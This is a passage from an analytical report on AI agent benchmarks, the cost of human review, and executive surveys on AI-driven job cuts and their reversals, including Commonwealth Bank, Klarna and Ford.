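Rabanser and colleagues, however, deliberately made tools time out, renamed their parameters and reordered their data, and most models coped well. Time-outs are probably easier to handle than empty search results because a time-out is obviously an error and often disappears on a second try, while an empty result looks like an answer. If so, a company should worry less about unreliable software than about data that only its staff know how to interpret.

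### Other people's knowledge and authority

Barres, Barton and colleagues argue in *Harder Than the Task* (November 2026) that organisational difficulty is a separate dimension of capability. Technical difficulty is how hard a job is once the worker has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to obtain those things from other people.

One example is a human resources employee who must determine the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential.

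The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify the published descriptions of 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 118 benchmarks were described as including any of six organisational features, such as divided authority, conflicting interests or conditions that change during the work. Just four were described as involving knowledge held by colleagues. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index was among the 118. The share of benchmarks described as including at least one of the six features is rising, and reached a third among those published in 2026.

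This is good evidence that benchmarks rarely measure organisational work, but not that agents are bad at it. To establish a separate dimension, somebody would have to hold the technical task fixed and vary the organisation around it. (Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which stands to gain if the field needs new benchmarks.)

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that experiment. It tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries or assigning staff. In one condition, the agent received every relevant fact. In the other, it had to ask a simulated colleague for some of them, for example that one driver had to be back by 10:00. With all the facts supplied, 5–28% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when the agent had to ask.

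The agents also had little sense of which facts to ask about. The test paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't, and agents uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second. The test is harsher than most offices in one way, because the colleague answered only questions about specific objects. An agent that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing, while a real dispatcher would probably have mentioned the driver.

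There is less evidence about authority. Li and colleagues included requests for access to a bank's internal software, where the agent first had to check the employee's role and approvals. Opus 5 scored 70.6% on the bank tasks, slightly above its overall average, so written approval rules don't seem to be a special obstacle. But in many firms it is also hard to know whose approval really counts, and Barres and colleagues found almost no benchmark that tests this.

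### How companies keep agents on a short lead

Companies that run agents have mostly responded to these problems by limiting what the agents do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners who build agents and 20 interview-based case studies. Its main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents in this group who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agents run at most ten before a human intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

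In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent follows a sequence that people set in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. In five cases, older systems and their security or compliance rules restricted what the agent could do. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

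Ritchie and colleagues interpret the short runs as a sign of limited capability, while Pan and colleagues say that teams deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control. Both explanations can be true, since a team has little reason to give up capability it can rely on. The ten-step figure is probably out of date, because the data come from April to November 2025. Many respondents also came through the researchers' own networks and events. Even if the number of steps changes, teams will still have a reason to limit runs where mistakes have serious consequences.

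A low score on whole, unassisted projects is weak evidence against using agents this way.

### The cost of checking

If people stay involved, the time they spend limits how much time the agent can save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, using the time graders took as an estimate of review time. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, and a reviewer needs 109 minutes to judge the result. Even if an agent produced perfect work instantly, completing and reviewing the task would be at most 3.7 times faster than having an expert do it.

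On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, GPT-5, a model from 2025, took about four and a half minutes per draft, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Experts averaged 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it gave a speedup of about 100 times, but that counted only the model's time.

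If the success rate is 74%, the best GDPval score in February 2026, and drafting time stays the same, the average time falls to about 219 minutes. That is 1.85 times as fast as an unaided expert. Half of the remaining time is review, and that share grows as the agent improves. These figures understate the agent's benefit if an expert can repair a failed draft instead of starting again, and overstate it if reviewers miss mistakes.

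*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with serious effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate.

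### When an unreliable agent still saves money

Suppose a person does a job at a cost of *H*. An agent attempts it for *a*, and a reviewer checks the result for *r*. The work is acceptable with probability *s*. If it isn't, the reviewer catches it with probability *d*, and a person then does the job for *H*. Otherwise the bad work goes out and costs the company *L*. The expected cost per job is

*a* + *r* + (1 − *s*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

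and the agent saves money if this is below *H*.

With invented figures of *H* = $200, *a* = $20, *r* = $30, *d* = 0.9 and *L* = $1,000, each failure costs an average of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $280. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time costs 20 + 30 + 0.6 × 280 = $218 per job, which is $18 more than *H*. It breaks even at a success rate of about 46%. If the reviewer catches every failure, the same agent costs $170 and saves $30 per job.

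| Success rate | Reviewer catches 90% of failures | Reviewer catches every failure | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $218 | $170 | $620 |
| 60% | $162 | $130 | $420 |
| 80% | $106 | $90 | $220 |
| 90% | $78 | $70 | $120 |
| 98% | $56 | $54 | $40 |

Deploying an agent with review can therefore still save money at a 40% success rate, roughly Claude Fable 5.2's rate on the Remote Labor Index, but only if the reviewer catches about 94% of failures. Without review, the agent must succeed 82% of the time to cost less than the person. Dropping review saves money compared with keeping it only if the agent succeeds more than about 96% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point without the arithmetic, noting that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

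The model assumes that every failed draft is worthless and that the person never makes a mistake, both of which count against the agent. It also assumes that reviewers never reject good work, which counts in the agent's favour.

It also treats *r* and *d* as separate, although a more careful review usually costs more and catches more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a similar formula in which the worker chooses how deeply to check, but it covers only the worker's own costs and has no term for *L*. An employee who spends an afternoon checking but doesn't bear the losses from missed errors has a reason to check less than the company would want.

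*s* is the hardest number to obtain because it has to reflect the company's own jobs, with their vague requests and odd databases, and a benchmark score is only a first estimate of it.

### Scores that understate use

A benchmark score can underestimate an agent's performance in use, and one reason is faulty marking. The automated tests in coding benchmarks can check for details that the task description never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports such tests in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, two of the best-known coding benchmarks. When Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the excessive requirements in the Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed solutions passed, enough to raise an agent's score by up to 12 points. Some of those solutions may have passed because the new tests were too loose, but when checked against earlier human audits, the method for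 finding bad tests wrongly flagged only 4% of sound tasks.

Testers may also allow too few attempts. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on about half of its single runs but solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries. A company benefits from retries only if it can easily tell which attempt worked. *GDPval* (2025) models a workflow in which an expert reviews each draft, requests another if it is unsatisfactory, and eventually does the job alone if none is good enough. For GPT-5, repeated tries raised the speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.39 times, because the expert has to review each new draft.

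A weak scaffold can also lower a model's performance, although a more elaborate one isn't always better. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two complete agent systems on 100 tasks. The larger system, OpenClaw, fully completed 31% and the smaller one, NanoBot, 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a subset measured more closely, OpenClaw typically took three times as long as NanoBot and used 19 times as much memory.

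Scores also go out of date. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32% of runs, less than half the rate of its successor, Opus 5. But GPT-6 Astra scored 58%, below the older GPT-5.4's 65%, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will help with its own work. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept using old models because new ones broke its workflows.

Benchmarks may understate performance in use most by leaving people out of the test. Tang and colleagues also ran 22 of their planning tasks with human operators and a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A third of the model's first plans were impossible to carry out, but the share fell below 8% after the operators rejected bad plans and the agent revised them up to twice. It fell that far even though 43% of the operators' replies to wrong plans left out the fact that would have corrected the plan. A benchmark that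 allows only one attempt would have recorded the first failure rate, while a company with a dispatcher on hand would get something closer to the second and pay for the dispatcher's time.

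## What companies decided and what followed

Survey estimates of the share of companies that have cut jobs or slowed hiring because of AI range from under a tenth to nearly nine-tenths. The highest figures include cuts and hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI, which are the decisions least supported by AI's measured performance.

### Cuts in anticipation of AI

The best-known evidence for such cuts is Davenport and Srinivasan's survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026). According to the breakdown quoted in Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use.

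The later press release, the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), divides 60% by 2% to get the ratio in its title. The 60% covers anticipatory cuts of every size, while the 2% covers only large cuts that followed real use of AI. For large cuts alone, the ratio is about ten to one. If each executive gave a single answer, at most 9% could have made smaller cuts after putting AI to use, so the ratio for cuts of any size is at least five to one.

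It is also unclear whether all of the 60% had cut jobs. According to the January article, they had "already made" the reductions, but the full report's wording, as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, is "actual or planned headcount reductions". The institute sells advice on getting value from AI, so its founders, Davenport and Srinivasan, have some financial interest in finding that companies do this badly.

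### What executives told central banks

Surveys run with central banks find far fewer cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked how adopting AI had affected their company's number of employees over the past three years and what effect they expected over the next three. More than 90% reported no effect on employment so far, and 89% reported none on sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity.

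Looking three years ahead, 63% of executives still expected no effect on employment and 26% expected a fall. The average forecast was a 0.7% fall in employment and a 1.4% rise in productivity. These averages are imprecise because executives could only say whether a change would be above or below 5%, and the researchers counted these answers as 7.5% and 2.5%. A planned 50% staff cut would therefore count the same as a 6% cut.

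Part of the disagreement with Davenport and Srinivasan may come from wording. An executive who cut staff last year because agents were coming could truthfully say that *adopting* AI has had no effect on employment. But wording can hardly explain the whole gap between 60% and under 10%. Including small firms can't explain it either, because the results for three of the four countries give large employers more weight.

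How respondents are recruited may matter more. The central banks' panels don't pay respondents, and staff on the US panel verify each respondent's identity. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of narrow groups were impostors. The central banks' figures are therefore more trustworthy for the typical company.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses 734 responses to a survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, collected from November 2025 to January 2026. Adoption was widespread, but most companies planned to spend little. The median company with at least 500 workers expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or $258 per employee, and the median smaller company $12,500, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. *How Much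 Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average from a March survey, $2,068 per employee, because a few firms spend very large amounts, but more than half planned to spend $200 or less. Most companies have therefore decided to buy some licences, and low benchmark scores have little bearing on that decision.

The finance chiefs expected AI to reduce US employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with a 95% interval from 262,000 to 741,000. Large companies expected to shrink slightly and small ones to grow slightly. When asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, 50% of the finance chiefs wrote that it would replace none, 6% were unsure and 44% named some. In March, the press reported that 44% of finance chiefs were planning AI job cuts. That figure probably comes from this question. If so, the press overstated the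 result, because a company can hand a responsibility to AI and keep the person who had it.

Chief executives gave the most optimistic answers. Between 26 January and 17 February 2026, the consultancy KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of US companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9% planned to reduce their workforce that year because of AI investments, 55% expected to hire more as a direct result of AI, and 36% expected no change. With only 100 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% figure is roughly 5% to 16%. Companies in the 55% could still shrink, since a firm can recruit AI specialists and end the year with fewer employees.

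### Why the figures conflict

Two more surveys show how much the results depend on the question. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes McKinsey's annual survey, which covered 1,719 people of all ranks in May and June. The consultancy Mercer asked about the next two years, and 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to drive "at least some" headcount reduction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. That wording is broad enough to include the head of a company with 50,000 employees who expects to lose one post to software.

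The table paraphrases the questions and puts those about the past first.

| Question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has adopting AI changed your number of employees in the past three years? | Executives in four countries | Under 10% |
| Did AI contribute to a smaller workforce in the past year? | People of all ranks at organisations using AI | 14% |
| Have you cut headcount (or perhaps planned to) in anticipation of AI? | Executives in 11 countries | 60% |
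| Will you cut your workforce this year because of AI? | US chief executives | 9% |
| Will AI reduce your headcount in the next year? | People of all ranks at organisations using AI | 39% |
| Will AI reduce your number of employees in the next three years? | Executives in four countries | 26% |
| Do you plan AI-related cuts in some areas in the next two to five years? | Chief executives worldwide, KPMG's 2025 survey | 35% |
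| Will AI cause at least some headcount reduction within two years? | Chief executives, Mercer | 99% |

KPMG reported figures of 9% and 35% within a year. The 35% figure covers a longer period, includes cuts in any part of the company, and comes from a worldwide sample.

Hiring freezes add to the confusion because they shrink a company only as people leave, so an executive can freeze hiring and still report no cut. The Return on AI Institute's "nearly 90%" includes the 29% who were hiring less, while KPMG's question about reducing the workforce probably misses most of them. Freezes also seem to be the main way companies expect to shrink. When Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected AI to lower employment how this would happen, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people. But it is hard to say how many freezes are due to AI. Work Forward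 reports that two-thirds of chief executives told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about both the economy and AI.

Layoff counts have a related problem, because they rely on the reason the employer gives. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 49,135 US layoffs that employers attributed to AI in the first months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Some of these companies cut jobs to pay for data centres, not because AI had taken over any work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that other companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

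### Forecast cuts and actual cuts

In McKinsey's mid-2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their headcount over the next year. A year later, 14% reported that it had contributed to a decline, and 8% reported an increase. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting a decline then rose to 39%. Both surveys counted a change of less than 3% as little or no change, so these figures leave out small declines.

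The overshoot fits what Yotzov and colleagues found when they compared executives' ordinary forecasts with results a year later. They describe the forecasts as accurate, and companies that expected to grow faster usually did. But the forecasts were too extreme. In one of their panels, companies that forecast employment growth ten points higher than others grew only about five points faster.

Executives predict their use of AI more accurately than the job cuts that will result. In June 2024, 45% of firms in the Richmond Fed's region expected to automate tasks with AI by 2026, and results through December 2025 generally matched or exceeded expectations, according to a summary in AllMind's *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*. The mistake therefore seems to lie in assuming that automating tasks will eliminate jobs. Many executives who predict AI job cuts evidently don't make them, which is good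 news for anyone worried about rash decisions. In a November survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, only 11% had fully built AI into their workforce planning (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*). Another 34% were discussing what AI meant for staffing but hadn't put it into any plan.

The effect on the whole economy also looks small so far. Goldman Sachs estimates the drag on US payroll growth at about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, including both slower hiring and layoffs, according to Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*.

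### The productivity paradox

A company that cuts jobs because AI has made its staff more productive needs to know how large the gain is, and executives' own answers don't agree with each other. Baslandze and colleagues measured the gain in two ways. They asked finance chiefs directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue (*Y*) and employment (*L*), and calculated the implied change in revenue per worker:

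Δln(*Y*/*L*) = Δln *Y* − Δln *L*

*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of the productivity gain from AI in 2025. When asked directly, respondents reported an average gain of 1.8%. The gain implied by AI's effects on revenue and employment averaged 0.6%. By this second measure, a company where AI raised revenue by 1% and cut the workforce by 0.2% would have gained 1.2%. Baslandze and colleagues call the gap a productivity paradox, after the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

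Their explanation is that staff work faster at once, but turning that into better products and more sales takes time. As support, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, as one would expect with a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives in the same survey. The match shows that the executives expect the revenue to arrive, which is weaker evidence than actual revenue.

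The gain could also be real but not appear in revenue per worker. If competitors all get faster and cut their prices, customers receive the benefit and revenue per worker doesn't change. Or employees may spend the saved time on low-value tasks. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* reports that teams using AI save about five hours per person per week and spend most of that time on such tasks. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for their staff. The survey can't separate these explanations, and both of its measures are executives' estimates in broad bands, such as "1 to 5%".

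Similarly, 80% of respondents to McKinsey's survey who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Whatever the cause, an executive who bases the size of a job cut on these reported gains is counting on labour savings that mostly have not shown up in profits.

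### Job cuts and returns

Gartner (2026) found that companies with high returns from AI were about as likely to have cut jobs as those with modest or negative returns. It surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions. If companies were cutting jobs because AI had taken over the work, those with the best results from it ought to have cut more often.

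Gartner concludes that layoffs create room in the budget but don't create returns. The survey supports the narrower claim that whether a company had cut jobs didn't predict its returns from automation. That would be expected if many of the cuts had other causes or came too early. Because the survey covers a single point in time, it can't show what would have happened to the same companies without the cuts. It also gives no evidence that cutting jobs lowers returns. The 80% should not be read as the share of large companies that replaced people with AI. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who worked on the study, told Angelo that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Gartner itself calls headcount reductions specifically attributable to AI "elusive".

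Other researchers think the cuts do harm. In an August essay for Fortune, the business researcher Mark Ma argues that AI layoffs turn employees against the technology, and that their attitude to it is one of the strongest predictors of how productive a company becomes with it. That is plausible, but if the effect were large, the companies in Gartner's survey that had cut jobs would probably have had visibly worse returns.

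Figures that seem to support keeping staff need the same care. The finance company Ramp reports in its *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) that businesses investing heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after adopting it. Growing companies tend to spend more on everything, so AI may have had little to do with the increase.

### Three reversals

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that team leaders were having to take calls themselves and that the bank had offered staff extra hours. The bank later cancelled the job cuts and admitted that it had assessed the situation badly.

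Even if it was accurate, the bank's claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify cutting 45 people, unless they had a lot of other work that was also disappearing. It amounts to about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a day only if each call took nearly an hour.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had relied on an AI chatbot to cut customer service costs. In 2025 it began recruiting human representatives again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied on the chatbot too heavily, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*.

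Ford had expected automated systems to take over much of its quality control. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after the AI tools fell short. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly believed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Agents fail in a similar way when they receive a written task without the knowledge their colleagues have. Only some of the 350 engineers had worked at Ford before, although many accounts describe them all as rehired. Ford corrected how it divided the work between people and AI but kept the tools, and it credits both the tools and the engineers for its recent gains in quality.

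Illingworth argues that none of the companies found the technology incapable of the work, and that they failed to count what people had been doing unnoticed. This explanation partly fits Ford but fits Commonwealth Bank poorly, because the ringing phones and overtime there were easy to notice.

### How common reversals are

Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how often companies reverse AI job cuts. Most surveys on the question come from firms with something to sell.

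*The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm. About 29% said their company had rehired for the same roles it had eliminated, and the share was highest in finance, at 44%. Around 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated the need for human quality control. Illingworth gives the overall rehiring figure as 32%, which is TechSpot's figure for the technology sector alone, so a mix-up seems likely.

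The 29% that had cut and refilled roles is probably a share of companies that had made AI-related cuts, which would mean that most of them had not refilled the roles. In October 2025, Gartner found that only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount while adopting AI. Customer service is among the work most exposed to AI, so it would be odd if 29% of all companies had already both cut and refilled roles.

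Careerminds, which sells support for laid-off workers, reports far more rehiring. According to HCAMag, nearly a third of employers had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. The two surveys must have sampled different kinds of employers. A staffing firm gains when companies decide they need people after all. Careerminds' interest is less obvious, because its business depends on layoffs.

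Lucy Beaumont, an executive at SHL, which sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies don't always announce when they reverse cuts, partly because shareholders may have liked the cuts. She gave no count, but if her impression is right, some reversals never appear in news reports, and anonymous surveys could find more of them.

None of these figures is compared with how often companies refill roles they cut for ordinary reasons. That comparison is needed because companies have always laid people off and later found that they needed some of them. TechSpot also mentions records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies that show a steady rise in rehiring. These records are better evidence than managers' memories, but former employees can return for reasons unrelated to AI. Forrester and Gartner forecast that about half of AI-related cuts will be reversed, but forecasts are not evidence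 that reversals have happened.

In an April 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. The 55% could include companies that regret only a few of their cuts, such as five out of 100.

### Automation that lasted

Some of the clearest successes are in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support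 from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

That estimate comes from the person who did the work, and GitHub sells AI coding tools. Even if it is several times too high, the saving is large, and it is on work that companies used to avoid because it took so long. An executive who had refused to try agents on this work because they fail most freelance projects would have made a mistake.

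IBM's human resources agent, AskHR, answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person, according to company figures that Illingworth cites. The figure doesn't measure how often the answers are right, and an employee who gives up might count as a success. IBM still runs the agent, and in February 2026 the company announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the US, including for "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do". Illingworth treats this as a reversal, but the new recruits are not replacing the agent.

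These cases mainly have the kind of task in common. In a software rewrite, the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both, compare the results, and keep using the old one until the new one works. Many human resources questions can be answered from a written policy, and a person can handle the rest. Ford's inspectors had no such reference for much of what they knew, and a bank's callers can be unhappy in ways that a count of calls doesn't measure.

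Commonwealth Bank cut the roles before checking its estimate against its actual call volumes, whereas a team that rewrites a program can find its mistakes before anything depends on the result. The comparison is rough, because these are famous cases and companies rarely publicise failed rewrites. But it is consistent with the tests, in which agents do best where somebody can easily check their work.

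### Whether companies can tell

How soon a company discovers a bad decision depends on what goes wrong. If too few people are left to answer the phones, the rest are working overtime within days. Missed defects in a car may take months or years to appear as warranty claims, and by then the engineers who would have caught them may have gone elsewhere. Beaumont says that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off, and that those who would consider it ask for more money.

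Companies that measure AI's effects report much better results. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to boards or investors said they got high value from it, compared with 15% of those that neither measure nor report it. Tinkoff and colleagues use the term "high performers" for the 6% of their respondents who credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of operating profit. This group was twice as likely as other respondents to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact.

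Measurement may well help, but these comparisons exaggerate how much. A company with good results has more reason to report them to its board. Companies that don't measure are also less likely to qualify as high performers, however well they are doing, because a respondent can hardly credit AI with 5% of profit unless somebody has tried to estimate its contribution.

A hiring freeze is the hardest decision to check. When a company leaves 45 vacancies unfilled over two years, the remaining staff may absorb the work, customers may wait a little longer, and nobody sees what the missing people would have done. The cause of a mistake is obvious when a company cuts 45 existing roles and calls keep coming in. A company could measure the effect of a freeze by filling the vacancies in some offices and not in others. Otherwise, its executives will judge the freeze mainly by the wages it saved.

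## How benchmark results reach executives and how they are read

Few executives are likely to read a benchmark paper. They see its results in launch announcements, news articles and consultants' summaries, which tend to leave out the details a reader needs to judge whether a score contradicts a claim. Anyone can trace most of the route that the Remote Labor Index's scores take to executives, because every step except the last is public.

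### From 240 projects to "real work"

The index measures success on projects, but Scale AI introduced it as evidence about jobs, with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" The company chose freelance projects because each is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price, features that most jobs lack.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published Claude Fable 5's score with almost everything a careful reader would want: the kinds of project, the scaffold, the critic, the time limit, the budgets, and the fact that Scale's staff ran the human evaluations. It left out the 95% interval, which is roughly 11% to 20% for 38 successes in 240 projects.

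The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the same score but describes the 2025 set-up, which had a different scaffold and a limit of $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to $150. Someone who checks the leaderboard to see how the test worked will get the wrong answer.

The automation rate is the figure people repeat, but the leaderboard also breaks down early failures. Poor quality affected 46% of the failed projects, missing or unfinished work 36%, unusable files 18%, and inconsistencies between files 15%. A manager could use these figures to estimate the cost of checking, since a missing file is much easier to spot than a house whose shape differs between two drawings.

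The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* included the scaffold, the critic, the time limit and the warning that Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects. It left out the budgets and credited the grading to the Center instead of Scale. 新智元 included the budgets as well, so a news report can include these details.

Writers also repeated the Center's statement that the best score had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months without checking it against the numbers. It appeared in Import AI, The Decoder, 新智元 and AI vendor Inbenta's web page *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs*. The scores they quoted, 2.5% and 16.1%, differ by a factor of more than six. This discrepancy was minor, but a serious mistake could have spread just as easily.

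The description of the sample changed more. The Center reported a share of 240 projects, but headlines from The Decoder and Inbenta called it a share of "freelance jobs". The business newsletter COAI wrote in *show me the money* that "the machine finishes 16% of real work". The index leaves out most of Upwork's categories, so "real work" is far too broad. COAI's advice that readers track their own acceptance rate every month was better than its summary.

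The November result first appeared with less detail, labeled only "High effort" in Anthropic's table. According to a note below the table, scores come from each model's highest effort setting unless marked otherwise, so the label suggests that Fable 5.2 was run below its highest setting and might have scored better there.

Two days later, Hinchcliffe passed the score on to chief information officers, sensibly warning that it did not mean 41.3% of jobs would disappear and that it came from a restricted set of projects with particular tooling. But an analyst who relies on Anthropic's table can't tell clients what that tooling was.

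Hinchcliffe also noted that the best score had doubled about every three months. He warned against projecting this pace to 2030, then called it "more than adequate" for extrapolating "some major insights". The doubling can't continue for even half a year, because the score would pass 100% by about March 2027.

Companies don't publish their board papers, so outsiders can't check how the score appears in them. But a slide has room for a number and a short phrase, and an assistant preparing one in November could have found the phrases "freelance jobs" and "real work" ready to use.

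### Launch announcements

A company that announces a model chooses which tests to put first. OpenAI opened its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It then listed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. OpenAI also promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional work. The scores for professional work are much further down, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks, and the tables do not include the Remote Labor Index.

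Anthropic later gave Astra's score on the index as 20.8%. If OpenAI already had that score in September, it left out a result well above Fable 5's 15.8%. A score of 21% can be good for a given test and still look poor in a headline next to 98%, so a seller's choice of tests can mislead buyers even when the seller isn't hiding a loss. OpenAI did publish some losses, in tables that show Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and on Artificial Analysis's general index.

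The 99.9% also depends heavily on the scaffold. According to eWeek's buying guide for companies, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% with a neutral scaffold. The score rose to 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between calls. OpenAI discloses the changed settings in a footnote and says they better match real-world performance. That may be right, but a buyer who compares 99.9% with the 30.2% listed for Claude Opus 5 is partly comparing scaffolds.

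Independent guides can introduce new errors. eWeek's summary table puts Astra ahead in terminal coding by 18 points, but it compares Astra's 74.1% on DeepSWE with Fable 5.1's 55.8% on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench. In OpenAI's tables, Astra leads by seven points on DeepSWE and two on Terminal-Bench. The guide's main advice, to run both models on the company's own work and measure the cost per successful task, avoids this problem.

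Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why near-perfect scores are less informative than they look. They write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is its true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (for example, because test questions leaked into its training data), *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity. *B* is high when many of the questions are about as hard as the best models can manage. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, *B* falls, and noise accounts for more of the difference between their scores. A buyer choosing between two models therefore learns little from a test that both nearly ace, and more from one on which both often fail.

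The formula does not account for sellers choosing which scores to put at the top. Even if every benchmark were unbiased, a company that ran 20 and advertised the best three would give too favourable a picture.

### Old scores

Outdated scores mislead in the opposite direction, by understating what agents can do. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) told human resources executives on 16 June 2026 that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had "barely moved" since its launch. This was accurate, as the best score had gone from 2.5% to 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a contributor to the index at Scale AI, advised companies to base decisions on "the proof that exists" rather than projections. About two weeks later, the Center published Fable 5's score, which was nearly four times the old record.

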